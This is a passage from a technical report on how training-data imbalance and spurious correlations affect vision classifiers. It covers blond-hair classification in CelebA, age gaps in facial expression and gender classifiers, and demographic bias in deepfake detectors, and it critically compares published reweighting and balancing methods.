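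Balancing by hair colour alone somewhat improves group balance. If a developer removes images of non-blond people from CelebA's training set until half of the remaining images show blond people, the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

### Estimated and missing gender labels

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy without exact gender labels. Sagawa and colleagues trained it with lipstick labels in place of gender labels and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used those four groups and 37.8% for standard training at the same penalty.

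Other methods infer which images need more weight from the network's own errors. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer on held-out images from the same source as the training data, and weights each image by

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of images in the class, and γ controls how much extra weight errors get. With γ = 4, an image of a blond man with p̂ = 0.1 gets 30 times the weight of an image of a blond woman with p̂ = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works mainly because such weights bring the groups closer to balance.

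A blond man and a mislabelled brown-haired woman can both have a high loss, however. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose a method called POTER that does not use the loss to find important images. It compares training images with a reference set of validation images, mainly from the groups that contradict the cue. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, and here the cost depends on the distance between the features that a pretrained network extracts from two images. For each training image, the calculation gives a number f_i, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight is then

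$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where τ sets how unequal the weights can become. The method compares blond training images only with blond reference images, and non-blond ones only with non-blond ones. A mislabelled image usually lies far from the reference images of its supposed class, so it gets little weight. Blond men end up with 12.7 times the average weight, less than half of the 29.3 that weighting by group size would give them.

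Jo and colleagues list these results for CelebA:

| Method | Gender labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Progressive data expansion | training and validation | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| AFR | validation | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation | 89.8% | 92.8% |
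| LEIA | validation | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| POTER | validation | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on a dataset that includes many copies of each image the first one misclassified. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the validation labels to estimate gender for the training images and then applies group DRO. LEIA, from 2026, uses low-rank adaptation, which changes a trained network through a small number of extra parameters. POTER has the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods that use only validation labels.

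The differences between the highest-scoring methods are smaller than they look, because the test set has only 180 blond men and one percentage point is about two people. Repeated training runs do not measure the uncertainty from this small sample, because they all use the same test images. The baseline of 47.7% is also far below the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning standard training. In their own runs, Just Train Twice scored lower, at 75.6%.

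Some newer results are not comparable, because they come from altered versions of the dataset. One version in *HSFM* (2026) has 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. Gender predicts hair colour correctly in 98% of these images, a much stronger association than in CelebA itself.

POTER has a clearer advantage when labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of CelebA's training labels at random, which reduced the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 89.3% to 54.8% and that of POTER from 90.4% to 78.2%. Random errors are especially harmful to a rare group. If 10% of hair labels were flipped, the men labelled blond would include about 6,700 who are not blond and only about 1,250 who are. A method that forms its groups from these labels would put its highest weight on a group in which 84% of the hair labels are wrong.

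CelebA's original labels also contain errors, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes in its own blond-hair experiment. If 1% of non-blond men were wrongly labelled blond, they would make up nearly half of the 1,387 men with that label. Similar errors in the test set would cause some of a classifier's correct predictions to be scored as wrong.

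A model's stated reasons do not replace these labels. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that answer questions about images. All of them cited the background at significant rates as a basis for classifying birds. None cited gender as a basis for judging hair colour, though many mentioned the person's gender.

### Balancing attributes within each gender

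Balancing CelebA by gender does not balance hair colour within each gender. Dropping surplus women at random from the training set would leave 68,261 people of each gender, but about 16,500 of the women and 1,387 of the men would be blond. Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, trained an attribute classifier on a version of CelebA balanced this way. Its true positive rates for blond hair still differed between women and men by 10.8 percentage points. Over nine attributes, including chubby faces, big noses and wavy hair, the average gap was 23.4 points.

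Subsampling can balance one attribute within each gender, but it quickly runs out of images when there are several. Li and Abd-Almageed therefore generated the missing combinations:

1. They trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on CelebA's training images. At each level of detail, a code of 512 numbers controls the face it generates.
2. People labelled a small set of generated faces with and without an attribute.
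3. For each attribute, the method selects the positions in the code at which all faces with the attribute have similar values, together with those at which every face with it differs clearly from every face without it.
4. It copies the values at these positions into a new random code and generates a face. For hair colour, it does this only at the level of detail that controls colour.

The attribute label comes from the copied values, so the method doesn't need a classifier that may already be biased. The researchers then added these faces to real photographs until each attribute was equally common among women and men. (Fully synthetic training sets, by contrast, contain no photographs.)

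The table compares this with other ways of building the training set. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and higher is better. The gap in true positive rates is in points.

| Training set | Precision, blond hair | Gap, blond hair | Precision, nine attributes | Gap, nine attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by gender only | 92.0% | 10.8 | 74.7% | 23.4 |
| Resampled photographs | 87.0% | 4.3 | 68.8% | 9.4 |
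| Generated faces, earlier method | 90.6% | 3.6 | 72.6% | 19.3 |
| CAT | 92.1% | 3.5 | 72.6% | 8.4 |

The earlier method, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, labels generated faces with a classifier trained on CelebA. For blond hair, CAT narrowed the gap about as much as resampling did but without the loss of precision. Over all nine attributes, it lost 2.1 points. The results are less convincing for attributes such as pointy noses, where equal true positive rates may only reproduce the gender bias in CelebA's labels. Research on generated faces for this task continues, for example in *SAGE* (2026).

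### What the other groups lose

Nearly all the remedies reduce average accuracy. Critics call it "levelling down" when a method achieves equality partly by making better-served groups worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to such losses when they are not strictly necessary and do not directly benefit the worse-off group.

Blond men make up under 1% of the data, so percentages don't show how many people each method helps or harms. The next table converts published results into numbers of people, assuming 10,000 people in the same proportions as the training set, 85 of them blond men. It compares each method with standard training in the same source and assumes that blond men are the worst-performing group under both.

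| Method | Change in average accuracy | Blond men newly classified correctly | Net additional errors in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer refitting, Kirichenko and colleagues | −4.0 points | 35 | 435 |
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | −2.0 points | 35 | 235 |
| POTER, Jo and colleagues | −3.7 points | 36 | 406 |
| LEIA, Jo and colleagues | +0.3 points | 32 | 2 |

Last-layer refitting causes about 12 errors in other groups for every blond man it helps. If another group has the lowest accuracy after refitting, blond men gained more than the table shows, but the ratio would still be about ten to one.

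As in the smile example, some loss is unavoidable when the test data contain the same association as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression models. But LEIA improved accuracy for blond men almost as much as POTER did, without measurably reducing it for everyone else, which suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. POTER ranks first if worst-group accuracy is the only measure, but compared with LEIA, it classifies about 5 more of the 85 blond men correctly and makes about 400 more errors on other people.

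The extra errors probably fall mostly on people with light brown or grey hair. Balancing all four groups removes the association between hair colour and gender, but it trains the classifier as if half of all people were blond. Without balancing, a "blond" label requires evidence of 48 to 1 for men and 3 to 1 for women. With balancing, even odds are enough for both, so more doubtful cases receive the label. A developer could instead weight the images so that 15% of each gender is blond, the share in the full training set. The label would then require evidence of 5.7 to 1 for both genders. This should produce fewer false "blond" labels than full balancing, but it would miss more blond people of either gender, and its worst-group accuracy would probably be lower.

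## Age in expression and gender classifiers

Expression classifiers sort photographs of faces into categories such as anger, fear and neutral. Researchers are studying them as a way to detect low mood or cognitive decline in older people, although the training photographs mostly show younger adults. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) notes that only six of the 31 studies covered by the systematic review *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) examined how age affects accuracy. Wang therefore measured how much accuracy five published models lose on older faces, and tried to establish whether the faces or the models cause the loss.

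### The age gap in five models

QCS and POSTER++ each come in one version trained on RAF-DB and one trained on AffectNet, both collections of labelled web photographs. The third architecture, NLA, comes only in a RAF-DB version. Comparing the two versions of one architecture shows the effect of the training dataset, and comparing architectures trained on the same dataset shows the effect of the architecture.

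The test photographs come from FACES, a studio database of 171 adults. It has 58 young people (19 to 31 years), 56 middle-aged people (39 to 55) and 57 older people (69 to 80). Each person posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face twice, with the same lighting and background every time. These are the models' accuracies in percent:

| Model | Training data | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Gap, young to older |
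|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 11.7 |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 | 14.7 |

All five gaps are statistically significant. The AffectNet models were more accurate at every age, but their gaps were about as large as the other models'. The comparison included so few people that it could have missed a difference of several points between the gaps for the two training datasets.

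### Neutral faces read as sad or angry

The training dataset clearly affected which expressions the models got wrong. The next table shows how many points of accuracy people and models lost between young and older faces. The models can also output "surprise", which was not an option for the human raters, so these figures exclude it.

| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
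| Neutral | 60.7 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Sadness | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Disgust | 1.3 | 30.5 | 13.1 |
| Fear | 0.0 | 37.3 | 1.9 |
| Anger | −2.2 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| All | 11.7 | 16.3 | 8.6 |

Neutral faces account for 86% of the AffectNet models' total loss. These models recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but about 31% of older ones, and they classified 62% of the older ones as sad or angry. The RAF-DB models lost most of their accuracy on fear, disgust and anger.

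FACES has equal numbers of each expression, but a resting face is usually neutral, so the average over all expressions understates how much the AffectNet errors could matter in a care home. If 70% of the images there showed a neutral face, 6% showed each of the other five expressions, and the losses in the table still applied, the age gap would be 43 points for the AffectNet models, 12 for the RAF-DB models and 10 for people.

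### What makes older faces harder

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from the faces themselves, Wang used two measures that don't involve the five models. The first was a set of ratings of the FACES photographs by 154 people. They chose the intended expression 85% of the time on young faces and 76% on older ones, a difference of 8.6 points before rounding. Older raters had no advantage on older faces.

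The second measure was a simple classifier that used only geometry, with no information about wrinkles or skin. Software located 68 points on each face, and the classifier received the distances these points had moved from the same person's neutral photograph. When trained separately for each age group, it correctly classified 87.1% of the young faces but only 78.8% of the older ones. A version trained on young faces and tested on older ones reached 75.9%, so most of what it had learned about young faces also applied to older ones. Because the method measures movement from the neutral photograph, it cannot test neutral faces, where the AffectNet models did worst.

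Wang concludes that the models account for most of the gap. The averages do not support this for the AffectNet models, which lost 11.7 points while people lost 8.6. The evidence is much stronger for individual expressions. The AffectNet models misclassified 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters labelled correctly. The difficulty people had with each photograph explained 29% of these models' age effect on neutral faces and almost none of the RAF-DB models' age effect on anger, disgust and fear.

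The gap also remained after adjustments for lighting and expression intensity. Wrinkles are harder to rule out as a cause. Wang rejects this explanation, but the study did not test the effect of adding or removing wrinkles, and a model could mistake the lines on a resting face for a frown.

### Refitting the final layer on older faces

As with blond hair, a network that makes bad decisions about a group may still have learned the right features. Wang froze each network and trained a new final layer on FACES photographs of 36 young people, 36 older people, or 18 of each. All three versions then classified the same held-out people. The first three columns of results give accuracy on older people, the last on young people:

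| Model | Trained on young | Half and half | Trained on older | Trained on young, tested on young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 87.8 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 98.5 |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 86.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 97.6 |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 78.2 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 96.6 |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 73.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 94.7 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 74.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 94.2 |

Training the final layer on older rather than young people raised accuracy on older faces by 6.1 to 13.7 points. The half-and-half version achieved 76% to 94% of that gain with only 18 older people. The networks' features therefore contain enough information to classify older faces much more accurately than the published final layers do.

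The accuracy gap between young and older faces was 11 to 21 points when the layer was trained on young people, and about 4 points or less when it was trained on older people. For the three RAF-DB models, part of this reduction came from lower accuracy on young faces, which the published figures imply fell by at least 3 to 7 points.

The experiment varies the age of the people in the training data, so it shows that leaving older people out when training the final layer can create an age gap, at least within FACES. It does not show that a shortage of older faces in RAF-DB or AffectNet caused the original gap, because Wang neither measured nor varied the ages in those datasets.

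At least two other causes would produce the same result. One is the difference between web and studio photographs. Training a new layer only on young people from FACES raised QCS's accuracy on older faces from 78.2% to 87.8% in the AffectNet version, and NLA's from 46.8% to 74.5%, although part of this gain comes from removing "surprise" as a possible answer. Another cause is how tightly the software cropped the face, to which the RAF-DB models were very sensitive. With a wider margin, their accuracy on young faces fell by 26 to 44 points, and two of them stopped recognising any happy faces.

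The other possible cause is the training labels. If annotators labelled resting older faces as sad, the models would have learned to do the same. Refitting the models on correctly labelled faces would then fix the error, regardless of how many older people the original dataset contained. Chen and Joo found an age difference in "happy" labels, which makes this explanation plausible, but they called for datasets with more people over 60 to check it.

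### How many older people the training sets contain

RAF-DB has age labels assigned by people. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) counted these labels in a test set of 2,876 images and kept the training set's proportions similar. People aged 70 or over make up 3.2% of the test images. Of those images, 3 show fear, 3 anger, 8 disgust, 13 sadness, 22 a neutral expression and 37 happiness. The training set is four times as large, so it probably has about a dozen older faces showing fear and another dozen showing anger.

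FACES covers six expressions, leaving out surprise. Of these six, fear, disgust and anger have the fewest older faces in RAF-DB, and the RAF-DB models also lost the most accuracy on them. This is consistent with the models having had too few examples, but it is weak evidence, because these three expressions are also rare among younger people in RAF-DB and may simply be harder to classify.

Xu and colleagues also trained their own network on RAF-DB. Its accuracy, averaged over the seven expressions, was 60.8% for people aged 70 or over and 74.9% for those aged 20 to 39. Only three of the older faces showed fear, so getting one more of them right or wrong changes the older group's average by almost five points.

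*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) used DeepFace, a face analysis program, to estimate ages in AffectNet, which has no age labels, and in RAF-DB and two other expression datasets. DeepFace classed about 1% of the people across all four datasets as over 54. The true share is probably higher, because DeepFace seems to move extreme ages towards the middle. For example, it put fewer than 5% of the images in each dataset in the 0 to 15 age range, but human labels put 5.5% of RAF-DB's test images between 0 and 3.

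The same estimates suggest an association between age and expression. There are 23 angry and 34 sad faces for every 100 neutral ones at ages 16 to 32, and 41 angry and 45 sad faces for every 100 neutral ones at ages 33 to 53. A model trained on such data could learn to treat signs of age as evidence of anger or sadness, and the AffectNet models err in that direction. However, the association is too weak to explain a loss of 61 points unless it becomes much stronger at higher ages. DeepFace may also have overestimated some people's ages because they were frowning.

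A group's scarcity in a dataset and its association with particular labels can have very different effects on a model. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) varied the two separately for gender, in training sets of about 117,000 AffectNet images. Removing all women only slightly reduced the share of women's expressions that the model recognised, except for anger, where the change was about 20%. But when women were missing only from the happy images, the model recognised fewer than 40% of happy women, compared with more than 85% when women made up over a tenth of those images. The tests did not include a comparable experiment on age, and the results for gender may not carry over.

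### Giving older faces more weight

*Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of age imbalance in the training data. The researchers estimated the age of everyone in 257,168 AffectNet images and trained two versions of each of three networks. The standard version gave more weight to rare expressions, regardless of age. The other gave more weight to rarer combinations of age and expression, so that every combination had the same total weight, as in the weighting for blond hair.

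Gaya-Morey and colleagues also tested on the older people in FACES, and their standard networks often classified neutral faces as sad or angry, as Wang's AffectNet models did. Both studies used the same 57 older people, so their agreement shows that the error occurs in several models, but not that it would occur with other older people.

The table gives F-scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the expressions other than surprise:

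| Network | Training | Children | Adults | Older people | Gap, adults to older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | standard | 77.79 | 83.05 | 73.29 | 9.76 |
| MobileNetV3 | weighted by age | 75.65 | 80.35 | 76.20 | 4.15 |
| Swin | standard | 74.42 | 82.61 | 75.35 | 7.26 |
| Swin | weighted by age | 75.88 | 84.16 | 80.43 | 3.73 |
| ConvNeXt | standard | 78.10 | 84.45 | 75.28 | 9.17 |
| ConvNeXt | weighted by age | 76.95 | 85.20 | 81.40 | 3.80 |

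Weighting cut the gap between adults and older people by about half or more. For Swin and ConvNeXt, the gap narrowed because scores rose slightly for adults and more for older people. For MobileNetV3, nearly half of the reduction came from lower scores for adults. The size of the remaining gap is hard to interpret because the photographs of adults come from five databases and those of older people only from FACES. The change in the gap is easier to interpret because the test images were the same before and after weighting.

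The weighting experiment is better evidence than refitting that AffectNet's composition contributes to the age gap, because the networks learned from AffectNet itself. It does not show whether the scarcity of older faces or an association between age and expression is responsible, because giving every combination the same total weight increases the influence of older faces and also removes any such association. Weighting also adds no new older faces, so the experiment cannot show how much collecting more of them would help.

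### Balanced data for gender classifiers

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, changed the training images for classifiers that label a face male or female. They combined UTKFace and FairFace, added images from other collections to fill gaps, and balanced the result across combinations of age, race and gender. They called the new dataset BalancedFace, which is unrelated to BUPT-BalancedFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019, *FairFace*) had already built FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 images, to balance race.

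Bahiru and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each of the three datasets. They froze a pretrained network and trained only new layers at the end. The table gives true positive rates for women and then for men, which are the percentages of women labelled female and of men labelled male.

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0 / 80.1 | 79.2 / 74.7 | 78.5 / 76.0 |
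| Black | 55.0 / 92.5 | 65.0 / 75.8 | 72.1 / 73.5 |
| East Asian | 88.2 / 70.1 | 84.5 / 68.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Indian | 76.0 / 89.0 | 75.5 / 76.1 | 77.3 / 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5 / 65.0 | 80.7 / 70.3 | 79.0 / 71.5 |
| 0–2 years | not reported | not reported | 68.4 / 68.3 |
| 3–9 years | 85.0 / 65.0 | 83.3 / 52.4 | 80.2 / 54.8 |
| 20–29 years | 89.1 / 84.5 | 83.8 / 68.9 | 81.9 / 73.0 |
| 40–49 years | 79.5 / 91.0 | 72.4 / 83.5 | 72.1 / 82.9 |
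| 60–69 years | 68.0 / 93.5 | 57.9 / 88.4 | 63.2 / 85.5 |
| 70 years and over | not reported | not reported | 72.4 / 80.0 |

The classifier trained on BalancedFace had the most even results by race. Among women, the difference between the best and worst racial groups fell from 19.5 points with FairFace to 8.9 with BalancedFace, mainly because the rate for Black women rose from 65.0% to 72.1%. Among men, the difference was already small and fell only from 7.9 to 6.5 points.

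Other groups did worse than with FairFace. The rate fell by 3.5 points for East Asian women, 2.3 for Black men, 1.7 for Southeast Asian women and 0.7 for White women. Among age groups, the rate rose by 5.3 points for women in their sixties but fell by 2.9 for men of that age and 3.1 for girls aged 3 to 9.

Bahiru and colleagues describe the loss of overall accuracy as minor but give no figure for it. The loss looks larger than that when BalancedFace is compared with UTKFace, because its rates were 4.8 to 11.5 points lower for both genders in all four age groups that can be compared. BalancedFace was meant to help women in their sixties, but even their rate was lower with it (63.2%) than with UTKFace (68.0%).

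These comparisons are unreliable. The researchers split each dataset into its own training and test images, so they apparently tested the three classifiers on different photographs. A lower rate could mean the BalancedFace test images are harder, and a smaller gap could come from a more even test set. The datasets also differ in size and image sources, not only in balance.

Bahiru and colleagues say the results for infants and people over 70 are missing because UTKFace and FairFace lack these ages. But *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes UTKFace as covering ages 0 to 116, and the classifier trained on FairFace has categories for 0 to 2 and 70 or over. The older datasets may have had too few images of these ages for a reliable result. Without rates from those datasets, there is no way to tell whether BalancedFace improved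 accuracy for the oldest people.

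## Attribute imbalance in deepfake detection

A deepfake detector can flag genuine videos of people as fake if it treats an attribute they share as a sign of manipulation, or miss fakes of them if it treats that attribute as a sign of authenticity.

The smile calculation from the beginning of the report carries over. Suppose that half of a training set is fake, and that the visual evidence of manipulation is as strong as the evidence from the mouth was in that example. The table shows what a detector that minimises its loss would do with people in hats:

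| Share of hat images that are fake in training | Genuine hat images flagged | Fake hat images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 37.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 62.1% |

If hats are equally rare among real and fake images, the remaining risk is that the detector has seen too few of them.

Trinh and Liu, in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021), tested three detectors on faces balanced by race and gender, and found error rates that differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. One of the detectors flagged 14.0% of genuine images of women as fake, compared with 7.7% of those of men, according to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and Accurate Deepfake Detection*. The people in FaceForensics++, a common training set, are overwhelmingly White. Nadimpalli and Rattani, in *GBDF* (2022), labelled the gender of people in existing deepfake datasets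 by hand. They found that the proportions of women and men were skewed, and that detectors mostly did better on men.

### Forty-seven attributes in five deepfake datasets

Xu, Terhörst and colleagues (*Analyzing Fairness in Deepfake Detection With Massively Annotated Databases*, 2024) studied attributes beyond race and gender. They ran the classifier used to create MAAD-Face on frames from five datasets of real and manipulated videos, which gave them 65.3 million labels for 47 attributes. More than half of the labels, 38.3 million, belong to DeeperForensics-1.0. They then tested three detector networks (EfficientNet-B0, Xception and Capsule-Forensics-v2) on four of the datasets.

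The datasets were strongly imbalanced, and some pairs of attributes were strongly correlated. A poster on the study, *A Comprehensive Analysis of AI Biases in Deepfake Detection*, lists hair, skin and accessories among the attributes studied, alongside gender and ethnicity. All three networks had strong biases for many demographic and non-demographic attributes. In some cases, the error rate was several times as high for fakes with an attribute as for fakes without it.

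Plain accuracy would hide much of this. Celeb-DF, one of the datasets, has 5,639 fake videos and 590 real ones, so a detector that always answered "fake" would be right 90.5% of the time. The researchers therefore used the balanced error, which averages the error rates on real and fake images. To measure the effect of an attribute a, they compared the error rate on images with it (err⁺) and without it (err⁻), then subtracted the same comparison for random control groups, like those in the face recognition study of the same 47 attributes:

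$$\text{RP}(a)=1-\frac{\text{err}^{+}(a)}{\text{err}^{-}(a)},\qquad \text{CRP}(a)=\text{RP}_{\text{data}}(a)-\text{RP}_{\text{control}}(a)$$

If a detector misclassifies 12% of faces with a fringe and 4% of those without, its relative performance (RP) is 1 − 12/4 = −2. Control groups of the same two sizes might have error rates of 5% and 4%, for an RP of −0.25. Subtracting this from −2 gives a corrected relative performance (CRP) of −1.75, so sample size explains little of the difference. RP is asymmetric, because an error rate three times as high gives −2, while one a third as high gives only +0.67.

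Control groups of this kind can still understate the role of chance. The study took 30 frames from each video, and frames of the same person look alike. If all the bald faces come from a few videos, a control group drawn frame by frame would contain many more people, so its error rate would vary less.

For many attributes, the effect was similar on real and fake images. This does not fit the hat example, where a cue raises one kind of error and lowers the other. An attribute that raises both kinds of error may make manipulation harder to see, or may be too rare in training. Xu, Terhörst and colleagues suggest that the models learn questionable assumptions about some attributes, but their observational study did not vary the share of any attribute in the training data, so it could not establish that imbalance caused the errors.

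### Generated faces with every combination of attributes

In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) built a test set in which attributes were uncorrelated. They divided 25 attributes into groups such as hair colour, age and face shape, and listed all 46,656 possible combinations. They then generated four faces per combination with each of two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, and tested five detectors on the images. Because every test face was synthetic, the study measured how often detectors missed fakes, but not how often they flagged real faces as fake.

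For each attribute, the researchers compared faces with and without it while holding the other attributes fixed. They then averaged the difference in true positive rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For scores S in that range, this average has a simple meaning:

$$\int_0^1 P(S>t)\,dt=\mathbb{E}[S]$$

Their measure of bias is the average score with the attribute minus the average score without it. If fakes of bald people average 0.95 and other fakes average 0.85, the bias is 0.10, even if every score is above the threshold and the detector therefore detects every fake.

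Baldness and a lack of make-up changed the scores significantly in eight of the ten combinations of detector and generator. Wavy hair did so in seven, and a round or oval face in one. Fakes with blond hair were more likely to pass as real than fakes with black hair.

Four of the detectors had learned from FaceForensics++, so Lamsaf and colleagues could compare each detector's biases with the share of each attribute in that dataset. If scarcity made detectors miss fakes, the correlation should be positive:

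| Detector | StyleGAN faces | Stable Diffusion faces |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.03 | −0.93 |
| UIA-ViT | −0.16 | −0.81 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| CapsuleNet | −0.09 | 0.34 |

Only CNN-LSTM clearly fits that prediction. The other detectors learned from the same dataset, so attribute shares alone can't explain why the correlations have opposite signs. A generator may also produce some attributes more convincingly than others, which would make fakes with those attributes harder for any detector to identify.

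Some combinations are also odd, such as women and children with beards, because the facial hair options are a moustache, a beard or both, with no clean-shaven option.

### Balanced and imbalanced training sets of equal size

In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the training data. Their dataset contains 2,964 real and 23,712 fake videos of people talking. Eight generators made the fakes by animating a portrait to match a recording of speech. The real and fake videos are each balanced across two genders, four racial groups and six age ranges. The FairFace classifier supplied the first labels, and trained annotators checked them.

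In one experiment, the researchers compared a balanced and an imbalanced training set of 1,104 samples each. (The text gives this total, but the caption of the results table gives 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos per set.) The two sets had the same number of people, ratio of real to fake videos and mix of generators. In the imbalanced set, 65.3% of the people were men, 39.7% were White and 11.4% were Black; 27.3% were in their thirties and 10.1% were in their forties. A second experiment used 4,743 videos per set.

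The table shows the true positive rate, in percent, at a false positive rate of 1%. It also shows how unequal false alarms are across groups, measured as the sum of the distances between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points. For the eight groups formed by gender and race, a total of 27.3 means an average distance of 3.4 points. Each cell gives the result of balanced training first, then imbalanced training.

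| Detector | Fakes caught, 1,104 | Unequal false alarms, 1,104 | Fakes caught, 4,743 | Unequal false alarms, 4,743 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 96.4 / 88.5 | 21.9 / 60.2 | 99.5 / 97.5 | 41.1 / 51.1 |
| FTCN | 65.9 / 48.3 | 64.8 / 87.6 | 90.0 / 75.5 | 63.6 / 77.2 |
| TALL | 81.2 / 78.7 | 21.3 / 41.7 | 97.1 / 88.6 | 27.3 / 49.4 |
| Adapter | 94.9 / 86.5 | 16.5 / 36.8 | 99.9 / 95.5 | 14.3 / 29.8 |

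Balanced training gave better results in every comparison, but it did not make up for a smaller dataset. All four detectors caught more fakes after training on the larger imbalanced set than on the smaller balanced one. However, the smaller balanced set gave more even false alarm rates for all four.

The experiment changed gender, race and age together, so it does not show which of them mattered. The paper also does not report whether the skew was the same among real and fake videos, so the effect could come from the scarcity of some groups, from their association with the real or fake label, or from both.

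The estimates are also noisy. The test set has 291 real videos, or about 36 per group, so one extra false alarm raises a group's rate by almost three percentage points. For TALL trained on the larger sets, the 95% interval for unequal false alarms runs from 12.5 to 50.1 after balanced training and from 40.5 to 65.5 after imbalanced training. These intervals overlap, as do those for the other detectors. The agreement across detectors and training sizes is better evidence than any one difference, although every comparison uses the same test videos.

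Wu, Zhang and colleagues emphasise results at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where balanced training raised the Adapter's true positive rate from 79.9% to 97.8%. With 291 real videos, that limit allows no false positives, so the threshold depends on the real video with the highest score.

Two of the equalized-odds gaps for the smaller balanced set cannot be right under the paper's definitions. Xception's gap is 25.1 points, but its total for unequal false positive rates is only 21.9. No two groups' false positive rates can differ by more than that total, so the 25.1 would have to be a gap in true positive rates. Fakes make up about 89% of the test set, so such a gap would produce an accuracy difference of around 20 points or more, but the table lists 1.5. The Adapter's figures have the same problem.

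The researchers also trained detectors on three smaller imbalanced sets to compare several degrees of imbalance. Fairness did not worsen steadily. For Xception, inequality in false alarms was 31.8 with 945 videos, 67.1 with 1,150 and 23.6 with 1,489. Three of the four detectors had more even false alarms when trained on the 1,489 imbalanced videos than on the 4,743 balanced ones. Because the sets differ in both size and composition, the results do not show how much a given degree of imbalance harms fairness.

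Another test suggests that the detectors may have partly relied on who appeared in a video. The fakes in the standard dataset show different people from the real videos. When the researchers made fakes of the people in the real videos, Xception's AUC fell from 99.95% to 46.24%, which is no better than guessing, and the other detectors' AUCs fell to between 42% and 55%. The benefit of balanced training might therefore not carry over to detectors that rely only on signs of manipulation.

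### Filling the missing age groups

In *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset*, Joshi (2025) tried to supply ages that existing datasets lack. DeepFace, the age estimator from the previous section, classified only 5 of 1,575 real videos from Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ as showing people over 50, and none as showing anyone under 19. These counts are probably too low, as in the expression datasets.

Joshi reduced the number of younger adults, added real photographs from UTKFace, and used face-swapping software to make 2,639 new fakes. The finished dataset has 525 real items and between 697 and 764 fakes in each of five age groups.

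Detectors trained on this dataset had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every age group. The table shows how the results vary with the source of the real images:

| Age group | Real items from UTKFace | AUC: XceptionNet / EfficientNet / LipForensics |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 525 of 525 | 0.9999 / 0.9999 / 0.9996 |
| 10–18 | 525 of 525 | 0.9998 / 0.9999 / 0.9998 |
| 19–35 | 0 of 525 | 0.9970 / 0.9984 / 0.9918 |
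| 36–50 | 210 of 525 | 0.9971 / 0.9994 / 0.9967 |
| 51 and over | 520 of 525 | 0.9999 / 0.9999 / 0.9998 |

Detectors score highest on the groups that used to be missing. In those groups, almost all the real images are photographs from UTKFace, while the fakes are video frames. A detector could separate the two by image quality or compression without detecting manipulation. Adding real images from one source and fakes from another has created a new association between source and label, which may explain the high scores.

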